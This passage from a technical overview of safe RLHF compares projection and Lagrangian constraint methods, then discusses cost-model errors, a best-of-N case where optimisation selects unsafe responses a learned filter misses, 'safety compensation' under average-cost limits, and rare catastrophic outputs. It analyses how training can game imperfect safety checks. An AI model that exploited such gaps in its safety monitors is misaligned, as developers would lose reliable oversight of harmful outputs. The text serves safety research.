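L2 projection takes much less computation. SPARD's correction needs one extra gradient and no Fisher matrix. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that projection could be infeasible because it would have to search the enormous space of possible responses. Their objection applies to a limit on the cost of every response, but projecting onto a linearised limit on the average cost doesn't need such a search. A Lagrangian method is even simpler, since updating its multiplier needs only the average cost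 of a batch.

### Errors in the cost model

The cost model from the third round of Safe RLHF classified 86% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Training then changes the responses by rewarding those that score well, including those that score well by mistake. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as over-optimisation, in which the model's score keeps improving as training continues, while its real quality gets better and then worse.

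*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a simple case in which a program samples many responses, discards those that a learned filter rejects, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that 10% of responses are unsafe and the filter misses a tenth of them. Only 1.1% of the accepted responses are unsafe. But if unsafe responses have the highest rewards, the best of 100 accepted responses is unsafe 67% of the time. Reinforcement learning similarly favors high-reward responses that the cost model wrongly rates as safe, so developers need to keep checking the cost model on the current policy's responses. Safe RLHF collects new labels in each round for this purpose.

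### Severe outputs under an average limit

A limit on average cost is a weaker safeguard for language models than for robots, because a safe response can have a negative cost. In an example from Peng and colleagues, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was within the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer.

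They fix this by replacing $C$ with $\max(0, C)$, so that very safe responses earn no credit. This reduced the number of unsafe responses, but it also means the multiplier can only rise, as in ALaM.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high confidence that the trained model meets its limit, but the limit still applies to expected cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so the new model should exceed any given cost no more often than a reference model does. This covers severe responses as well as mild ones, but only relative to the reference. If the reference model gives dangerous instructions once in a thousand prompts, the constraint allows the new model to do so equally often.

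All of these constraints depend on harmful responses appearing in the data. If a model produces a catastrophic response once in 10,000 prompts, a batch of 1,000 responses contains none about 90% of the time. The cost gradient from such a batch carries no direct information about the catastrophic response, whether the algorithm uses that gradient for a projection or a penalty. Deliberate attacks, like those in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, can make such responses common enough to train on if the attackers think of the right prompts.
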